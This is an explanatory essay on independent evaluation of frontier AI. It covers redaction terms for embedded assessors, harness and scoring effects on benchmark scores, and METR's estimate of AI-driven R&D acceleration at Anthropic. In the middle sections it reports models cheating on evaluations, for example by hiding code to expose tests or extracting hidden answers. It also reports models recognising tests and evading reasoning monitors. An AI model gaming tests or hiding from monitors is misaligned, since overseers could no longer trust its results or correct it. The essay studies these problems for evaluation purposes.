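Apollo and Transluce both write their own reports and can describe how OpenAI's restrictions affected them. Apollo Research calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. It is a clear improvement on June, when OpenAI had to approve METR's post. It is also better than the rules for METR's risk report of May, in which METR did not always mention redactions. (The companies received a draft of that report a week before publication.)

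Readers can't check redacted evidence, even when a report describes what was removed. For example, Apollo might write, "We conclude that training did not encourage subversion, but OpenAI removed the details of the rewards that support this." Readers would know what was missing but would still have to trust Apollo's judgement. The more a developer removes, the more readers have to rely on the assessor's competence and independence.

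OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from its report, and almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce also can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI, although it will have access to at least one. Those results could be among the most important, because dangers that arise before release are a main reason for working inside a developer.

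The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will see more than the public because Transluce will give it the unredacted report. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to executives and then to the committee, or raise its concerns with the committee directly. These arrangements partly meet the AI Evaluator Forum's demand for unfiltered communication with boards. But nobody outside OpenAI and its foundation hears the appeal. An outside arbiter who could read the full text would make the right to object more useful.

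The AI Evaluator Forum would also put a time limit on redaction. Otherwise a developer could delay a report without forbidding its publication, and a warning about a model in use today may be of little use six months later.

### Whether OpenAI's terms match Altman's pledge

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent assessors would have "employee-like access". Several researchers say that the November agreements fall short of this. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks their work will be valuable, but he also concludes that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

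OpenAI replies that it gives assessors what they need. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get "deep access" to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, including those most important for assessing key safety claims. Spokesperson Gaby Raila said no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and OpenAI expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. The company also points out that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the approved list.

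OpenAI's approach has some merit. A team studying whether training rewards subversion needs training data far more than it needs everyone's messages. Narrow access is also easier to secure, and an assessor with a clear question may finish sooner. The agreements let outsiders see material that few had seen before.

But that doesn't make the access employee-like. Transluce, which has the most reason to describe its own terms accurately, says they are "not comparable" to such access. An employee can also follow an unexpected clue without asking the company to widen the agreement. So the critics are right about the November terms. They don't show that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, though, because it calls these agreements a first phase. Mowshowitz finds it a bad sign that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord, which asks for less, without mentioning Altman's promise. The terms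 agreed for 2027 should show whether he is right to worry.

### The dismissal of three employees

OpenAI added to these doubts when it dismissed three employees who worked on safety. The three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded assessors. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

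Two of the three link their dismissal to their contact with assessors, which OpenAI disputes. Korbak dealt with assessors as part of his role, but that doesn't show why he lost his job. An employer may dismiss someone who talks to outsiders for unrelated reasons, or may cite unrelated reasons to hide retaliation. Without the records behind the decisions, an outsider has no good basis for choosing between the two accounts.

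The dispute could affect assessments whoever is right. An OpenAI engineer who is unsure whether it is safe to tell Apollo about a problem may keep quiet. The AI Evaluator Forum asks developers not to retaliate against assessors, but its conditions do not explicitly protect employees who talk to them. In a future agreement, developers could promise that no one will lose their job for answering an assessor's questions honestly. The agreement would also need to give employees a way to complain to someone outside their own management.

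### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the two usual reasons for secrecy, that information may be dangerous to release or commercially sensitive. It proposes that assessors see much more than the public does and that they publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. How well this works depends on what the developer removes.

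The case for secrecy is strongest when the details are dangerous. If an assessor gets a model to explain a step in making a biological weapon, nobody should publish the step or the prompt that produced it. Without them, other assessors can't repeat the test, and readers can't judge whether the explanation would help an attacker. The report can partly make up for this by giving the number of attempts, the time they took, the testers' level of expertise and an independent biologist's rating of the answers. None of this would tell an attacker how to make the weapon. If a developer removed this information too, readers would be right to suspect that the developer had a reason other than public safety for doing so.

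Trade secrets are more difficult, because the same information can matter to both a rival and an assessor. A person familiar with past dealings between developers and assessors told Reuters that this was a major cause of disputes. For Apollo's first claim, for example, Apollo has to know what OpenAI rewarded in order to judge whether training encouraged subversion, but a competitor could use that information to train a better model. If OpenAI removes that information, readers can see Apollo's answer but cannot check it.

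Anthropic also excludes model architecture, which can affect how much of a model's reasoning appears in words that people or monitoring software can read. An assessor who can't examine the architecture may find it harder to judge whether that monitoring will keep working. The exclusion of legally privileged information may put some of the most revealing documents about a serious incident out of reach, because companies often ask lawyers to direct the investigation. Excluding customer data is easier to defend, because an assessor can usually describe what went wrong without naming the customer. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts an exception for customer data.

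Developers must also consider that their assessors work for their rivals. METR has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, and Apollo has tested models from both companies. Even a scrupulous researcher can't forget one client's training methods when working for the next. OpenAI keeps the assessors' work on its premises and has set out rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR (2026) describes its own precautions, which include security tests or audits at least once a year and regular reviews of who can open confidential material. Automated systems escalate any security alert that nobody has resolved within 12 hours.

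Separate teams for each developer would protect secrets better but would require more assessors, who are scarce. If six assessors had to wait six months before examining another company, the field would lose 36 person-months of work on other developers, compared with 24 for Apollo's whole pilot. Separation would also make it harder for assessors to use what they learned at one company when assessing another.

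Confidentiality also deprives the public of comparisons. An assessor that has worked inside two developers may know which has the better safeguards but be barred from saying so. A customer with two favourable reports may then not know which model is safer. If both developers allowed it, a government institute could read the unredacted reports and publish a comparison that revealed neither company's methods.

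## Choosing test methods and comparing results

Two competent assessors with the same access to the same model can report very different results, because each chooses the tasks, the prompts, the software around the model, the scoring rule and the number of runs. Some of these choices can change a score as much as switching to a newer model.

### Which tasks, and whose stopwatch

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that coding agents working without human help succeeded at 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves a finished model to users. Suppose one assessor builds a test from 80 monitoring tasks and 20 coding tasks, and another does the reverse. At these rates, the first would report about 68% success and the second about 36%, though both could accurately describe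 their tests as tests of AI research.

METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, also depends on the tasks. METR gives a model tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, then estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that such tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, tasks depend on other tasks, goals change, and people may disagree about whether the work was good.

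In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam tries to measure how much this matters, using figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does the tasks their own staff give it. At an 80% success rate, the models could do tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Part of that gap may arise because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, while Naam reports that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Even a full factor of ten would leave a gap of three or four times. Naam's benchmark figures are also partly extrapolations, since he predicts time horizons from a general index of AI capabilities. He has probably shown that METR's horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unaided in a real company, but his exact multiples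 are less reliable.

Estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as if it were known exactly. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of eight hours could be anywhere from about 3.5 to 18 hours.

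The time it takes for horizons to double moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. METR's chart is therefore much better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model has passed a fixed line. (The reanalysis could not rule out one problem that might affect the trend as well: METR may have had stronger programmers attempt the harder tasks.)

### GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%

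A model needs software, called a harness, to pass it information, carry out its actions and determine how much of its earlier work it can still see. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. People can solve all the games, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can continue from it.

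ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings as well as different harnesses. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the figures are 62.7% and 98.6%, so the gap is nearly as large.

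Reasoning effort is one of the simplest forms of elicitation, and its effect on the score depended on the harness. Going from low to maximum effort added 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. An assessor who used the Standard harness at low effort would have reported 17.5% for a model that could score almost 100%. That low-effort run also cost about $38,000, compared with about $19,000 for the best Provider Adapter run.

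OpenAI had found the likely reason two months earlier, when it looked into the low scores of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

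OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings that its customers use. ARC Prize replies that giving every company's model the same minimal interface makes comparisons fair, and that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. ARC Prize now publishes results from both setups with clear labels. That seems right, because people choosing between models need a different test from people who want to know what one model can do at its best.

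When an assessor is looking for dangerous abilities, the developer's own settings may not show everything a model can do. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, says that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with a published score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, so it needs an independent check. ARC Prize tried Astra with a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built its own maze solvers and planning tools. ARC Prize treats this as the joint performance of model and tools, since the people it tested had no such help. But an attacker would have the tools, so a test for danger should use the best harness that an attacker could plausibly get, even if this makes the result harder to compare with other models' scores.

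Readers can easily lose track of these conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra led by 55 points, not 92. The same correction could have erased a smaller lead.

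### GPT-5.6 Sol: three results from one set of runs

In the Astra case, the model ran under different conditions. In METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same runs gave results that differed by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR scored cheating.

METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment, or uses a strategy the task forbids, to improve its result. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the tests METR planned to run on its answer. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness.

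METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three scoring rules:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs with cheating, it is about 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* works out to be nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

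A company that wants to hand over a programming job and get honest work back should count cheating as failure. But this rule may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though finding a hidden answer is also an ability, and a worrying one if the concern is hacking.

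Discarding the doubtful runs was not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting estimate was 71 hours, but the top of its interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so the estimate means very little.

The results can move this far because of the way METR calculates a horizon. It fits a curve of roughly this form, where t is the length of a task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness:

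chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives two points on the curve for an earlier model: 50% success at 4 hours 49 minutes and 80% at only 27 minutes. The curve through these points is quite flat, with a steepness of about 0.58, and predicts about 43% success on eight-hour tasks. If a different scoring rule raised that by seven percentage points to 50%, the horizon would go from under five hours to eight. Rescoring a few long tasks can therefore change the horizon greatly. The choice of pass mark also matters, since this model's 50% horizon is almost eleven times its 80% horizon.

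An assessor who checked the records less carefully might also miss some of the cheating, count it as honest success and report a longer horizon. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so even assessors with the same scoring rule and equally careful checks could get different results.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but an outside assessor is in a weak position when part of its evidence comes from the company it is assessing.

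METR published all three figures and explained the rules. If one assessor had reported only 11.3 hours and another only 270 hours, readers would have thought the assessors disagreed about the model.

### How many runs are enough

A small number of runs can make two equally good models look different. Suppose an assessor gives each of two models ten attempts at a kind of hacking task, and the first succeeds three times and the second six. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the second model is twice as good.

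The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which true success rates are compatible with a result. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the two ends of the interval are:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

If one model succeeds in three of ten runs and another in six of ten, the 95% Wilson intervals for their success rates are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. Overlap alone doesn't prove that two results are compatible, but a direct comparison also indicates that these are. If both models had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still occur about one time in four.

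To plan a better test, the assessor can estimate how many runs each model needs. For true rates p₁ and p₂, a common approximation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Using 0.84 in the formula gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For true rates of 30% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.09, or about 40 runs for each model. For a 90% chance, the assessor would need a little over 50 runs for each. With 40 runs each, results of exactly 30% and 60% would have intervals of about 18% to 45% and 45% to 74%, which barely touch.

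Smaller differences take many more runs to detect. Telling 30% from 40% takes about 350 runs per model, nine times as many as for a gap three times as wide. Few assessors can afford this when each run is a long task that uses a lot of computing power. Those that can't may do better to report that the two models are too close to rank.

These formulas treat every run as an independent sample of the ability being tested. Forty attempts at one hacking task show how well the model does that task, but not much about hacking in general. Forty different tasks would be more informative. METR (2026) says it had increased its suite to 228 tasks, but even then only 31 took a person eight hours or longer. Repeating those 31 would reduce the random variation but would not show how the model does on other long tasks.

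### Models that recognise a test

More runs don't correct the error that arises when a model behaves differently because it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it detects a test. One assessor's tests are so artificial that the model detects 90% of them, and another's are realistic enough that it detects only 20%. The first assessor would find misbehaviour in about 1% of runs and the second in about 8%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the first assessor's margin of error, but the estimate would stay near 1%.

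This problem seems to be getting worse. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment. OpenAI's system card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that it showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better able to evade monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, concludes that without a change of course, future Astra models will always know when they are in a test. One comparison between two models can't establish that, but an assessor would be unwise to assume otherwise. He adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests without saying so, which means an assessor who only counts the times a model mentions the test will miss some cases.

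Test awareness can make a good result a reason for concern. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that the usual pre-release tests cannot determine whether this has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

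Realistic tests would narrow the gap between assessors, and so would comparing test results with records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. If a model never deceives its testers but sometimes deceives the developer's staff, the assessor learns that the model can be deceptive and that the test did not elicit this behavior.

### Attempts at common methods

The Frontier Model Forum complained in 2025 that technical standards were missing. Several groups have since produced standards or drafts, most of which cover how to run and report tests and leave the choice of test to the assessor.

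STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a reporting standard for the documents that developers publish about their models. It began with benchmarks for chemical and biological risks. A complete report should explain what threat a test relates to, how the questions and scoring work, how testers drew out the model's ability, how the model and people each performed, and how the developer interpreted the result. A reader could then see, for example, whether two companies had used different harnesses. But following STREAM doesn't ensure that a test is good, and two reports that follow it may still not be comparable.

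Besides its outline for a testing standard, NIST released draft practices for automated benchmark tests of language models in early 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft goes further than STREAM by advising on how to choose and run a benchmark as well as how to report it. It is voluntary, and because it covers only automated benchmarks, it would be less useful for measuring how far volunteers with access to a model get in a laboratory, or for reviewing a safety case.

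The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. It helps readers judge whether an assessor was in a position to do honest work. Two assessors could meet the standard and still choose different tasks, harnesses and scoring rules, as METR and ARC Prize do.

Government institutes have tried the more direct approach of testing the same model together. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a first joint exercise in 2024 on Meta's Llama 3.1, and a wider group of countries followed with exercises on multiple languages and on AI agents. The institutes found that technical settings and other details of the setup could affect the results, and that automated judges did not always agree with human reviewers. The exercises were largely meant to find such inconsistencies. The institutes have not yet agreed how far two institutes'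 results may differ before someone has to explain the gap. Laboratories in older fields set such limits by testing identical samples.

Together these efforts would make it much easier to find out why two results differ, but they would do less to ensure that either result is useful for assessing risk.

### Whether auditing has got ahead of the science

Ajeya Cotra thinks this second problem should come first. In her September 2026 essay, she argues that auditing depends on a science that does not yet exist, at least for the risk that people lose control of AI. An auditor needs a precise claim, an agreed way of testing it and some idea of what a good result would be, and she thinks the field has none of these. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Nobody can confidently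 predict how large the risk will be even a few months ahead, because AI may suddenly speed up its own development.

She calls outside verification valuable, but she wants outside groups to spend more of their effort producing evidence, by forming hypotheses about the risk and finding creative ways to test them. She also wants them to publish as much of this evidence as possible, so that readers can draw their own conclusions without having to trust the assessor's judgement.

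Cotra gives three reasons for publishing. Companies could learn enough about a rival's safety methods to try them out, which is legally and socially difficult to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from moving fast, could help set standards. Other experts could see which assessors do good work, so it would be harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

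The argument is convincing for loss of control. METR's difficulties testing GPT-5.6 Sol support it, since that test only tried to measure ability, which is presumably easier than measuring what a model would do if it could escape supervision. The argument is weaker for other subjects, because an auditor can check whether a company restricted access to its model weights, or ran the tests it said it ran, without any theory of how AI might take over. Waiting for the science would also leave developers to judge themselves, though Cotra does not propose to wait.

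There is a good case for standardising procedure and disclosure first, and it fits Cotra's argument better than it may seem. Even without a complete science of risk, rules could require assessors to state which version of the model they tested, which harness and effort setting they used, how many tasks they ran and how many times, and what they did about cheating. Such rules would also help to produce that science. ErnestScribbler could reanalyse the time horizons because METR publishes its code and data, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes, but one question remained open because the necessary data about the human testers was missing.

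Assessors have to keep some tasks private, because developers can train models on published ones, deliberately or by accident. Even a group committed to openness may withhold other details. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had an appendix on its methods but did not include its prompts or code. A standard should also require a plain statement of what the test cannot show, so that a company can't easily pass off compliance as proof of safety.

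### When models outgrow the test

Standardising the tests themselves is riskier, because models can outgrow them within months. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. When a model succeeds at some of the hardest tasks, METR has little basis for setting an upper limit. In late 2025, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. For Claude Opus 4.6, a few months later, Lee reports a range of 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 13. METR's David Rein wrote that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

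In January 2026, METR expanded its suite, increasing the number of tasks that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. By June, it could not get a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC-AGI-3 aged even faster. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, then Astra reached 62.7% on the same harness in September.

If a law had named METR's January suite as the official test, developers would have spent the second half of 2026 paying for results that METR itself did not trust. An outdated test can also do more harm than no test, because a regulator might treat two models as equally capable when both get nearly everything right, even if one is far better at work the test doesn't include.

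METR replaced its test again in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence on abilities that matter for AI research, which its full title describes as "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

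These results support arguments both for and against fixed standards. A standard fixed in 2025 would have included only the kind of task at which models improve fastest, and would have missed their weakness in judgement. But to know whether models have improved since 2025, readers need some continuity between the old and new tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

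Changes in how people use AI can also make a method obsolete. METR (2026) found that many software developers now have several AI agents working on different tasks at once. This makes it hard to measure how much AI speeds developers up by comparing how long individual tasks take with and without it.

A sensible standard would fix the rules for running and reporting a test, but let assessors replace the tasks if they give each new version a number. METR already does much of this. When it introduced its second set of time horizons, it kept the first available and compared the two. Most of the difference came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, and only a little from new testing software. A standard could require such a comparison with each new version. It could also make a test expire once the best models get nearly everything right, or once the confidence interval is too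 wide for the decision that depends on the result.

The new judgement tasks will need their own scoring rules. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but METR's researchers had to decide whether an evaluation designed by a model was useful, and other researchers might have been more generous. Assessors who use such tasks should have several people score each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, and should publish how often the scorers agreed.

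## An assessment from start to finish: METR at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI speeds up AI development there. No benchmark measures this directly, so they combined test scores, records of computing power, surveys and interviews. METR published its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November with much of its evidence missing.

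### The question

If a model helps its developer build the next one, the next one arrives sooner and can help even more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement when AI does the work with little or no human help. Each round could leave less time to check that the new model is safe, and METR was concerned that extreme and risky abilities might appear suddenly.

Anthropic also has a safety threshold that depends on the answer. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company would reach it when AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development and to have made its AI harder to steal. In August, it said it didn't believe it had reached the threshold.

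METR split the question into three parts: whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck such as a shortage of data or computing power would soon stop it. The first part is the easiest to measure, but measuring it doesn't show how much AI contributed, because a company can also speed up by hiring better researchers.

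### What METR had to work with

METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, that is a little over six person-months, about a quarter of the labour in Apollo's pilot at OpenAI. Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's own summary of the evidence METR received. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing power used in different kinds of training, and historical data on the efficiency of its training methods. METR also saw staff numbers, counts of code written, spending on AI agents, surveys of how much AI helped each team, and documents about research that AI had done on its own. It held about 15 interviews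 with key staff. The two sides agreed in advance on a wide range of interview topics, leaving out the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who it believes know more than anyone else at the company about measuring this kind of acceleration. They collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. This made the assessment less independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's staff to explain the company's data. But METR's view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so a team that stopped at the first set of documents might well have reached a different conclusion.

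### Measuring the acceleration

Most of the evidence METR could publish comes from one index. AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

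This figure includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including these models. Mowshowitz writes that, with the public models alone, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. An assessor with access only to the public models could not have ruled that out.

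The ratio also depends on the earlier rate. If a hypothetical developer's score rises by 10 points a year and then by 19, the acceleration is 1.9 times. But if the first period was unusually slow and a typical rate would have been 13.6 points, the acceleration is only 1.4 times. METR itself got 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It offers two explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

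Other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times, although Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a figure of about 2. METR's final estimate also draws on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This wider range is their judgement, whereas the range of 1.5 to 2.8 is a statistical interval for the index alone.

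The estimate applies only to "well-specified tasks", such as a programming problem whose answer is easy to check. METR is less certain about broader work.

### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power was growing, but that growth had not sped up in a way that would explain the scores. Rodriguez said that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

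The acceleration seems to start around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours at a time. That timing also fits the explanation that AI caused it. In interviews, staff described large benefits from using Claude. One said that colleagues had found promising lines of research only because they could give Claude ten ideas at once and see which worked.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model also estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example, if half of a project is coding and half is waiting for experiments, making only the coding 12 times as fast reduces the project to about 54% of its original time. The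 company would then work less than twice as fast, even if its programmers' estimates were correct.

METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Researchers told METR that AI still made its most important contributions by helping them with their work rather than by working alone, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

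The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that progress has sped up. METR reached the figure partly by ruling out other explanations, and could have missed one. A coincidence in timing is also fairly weak evidence at a company where many things change every month.

### Where the estimate could be wrong

METR lists reasons the acceleration could be smaller than it thinks. It may have given too little weight to causes other than AI, or to the possibility that Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow. The index also favours tasks with checkable answers, and AI may be improving faster at those than at other work. Against this, some growth rates had risen again recently, further automation could speed up research more, and the index has sometimes understated the growth in models' real-world effects.

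Rodriguez describes a more specific objection from the philosopher Toby Ord. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Ord argues that after allowing for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. That figure is below METR's statistical interval but inside its wider range.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores are not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says that the unpublished evidence made it take the estimate of twofold progress more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is fair, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it, so Ord's reading remains reasonable for someone who has only the public data. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested part of METR's result with public data.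 He expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced.

METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data and computing power, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in this finding, and Anthropic removed the analysis behind it from the public report. The report therefore contains even less evidence about whether the acceleration will continue than about whether it has happened.

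### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the removed material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

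Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a fuller explanation from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work, but said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

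The safety part of this argument is stronger than it would be for most trade secrets. If METR is right, a description of what makes Anthropic's research faster could help a less careful company speed up its own. But the same description would also be very valuable to a competitor, so the same redactions could be made for safety or commercial reasons, and an outsider can't tell which applied in a particular case. Letting a government institute read the full report would address both concerns. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use its legal powers to get the full report.

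METR says that the public must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for such an important question. It admits that the report isn't transparent about the evidence. Even with the full data, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it into one picture, so other experts might have drawn different conclusions from the same 100 pages.

A developer might normally use redactions to soften an unwelcome finding, but it is less clear whether this one was unwelcome to Anthropic. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the company planned to sell shares to the public later that month, and investors may like to hear that its models are improving twice as fast. But the finding is also awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down.

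McCandlish also said that this work was separate from that of the embedded assessors Anthropic promised in September, and had begun well before that promise. The two arrangements are easy to confuse because they overlapped for two weeks in October. The embedded METR team has better publication terms, because Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information from the team's reports.

### Whether Anthropic had found something different

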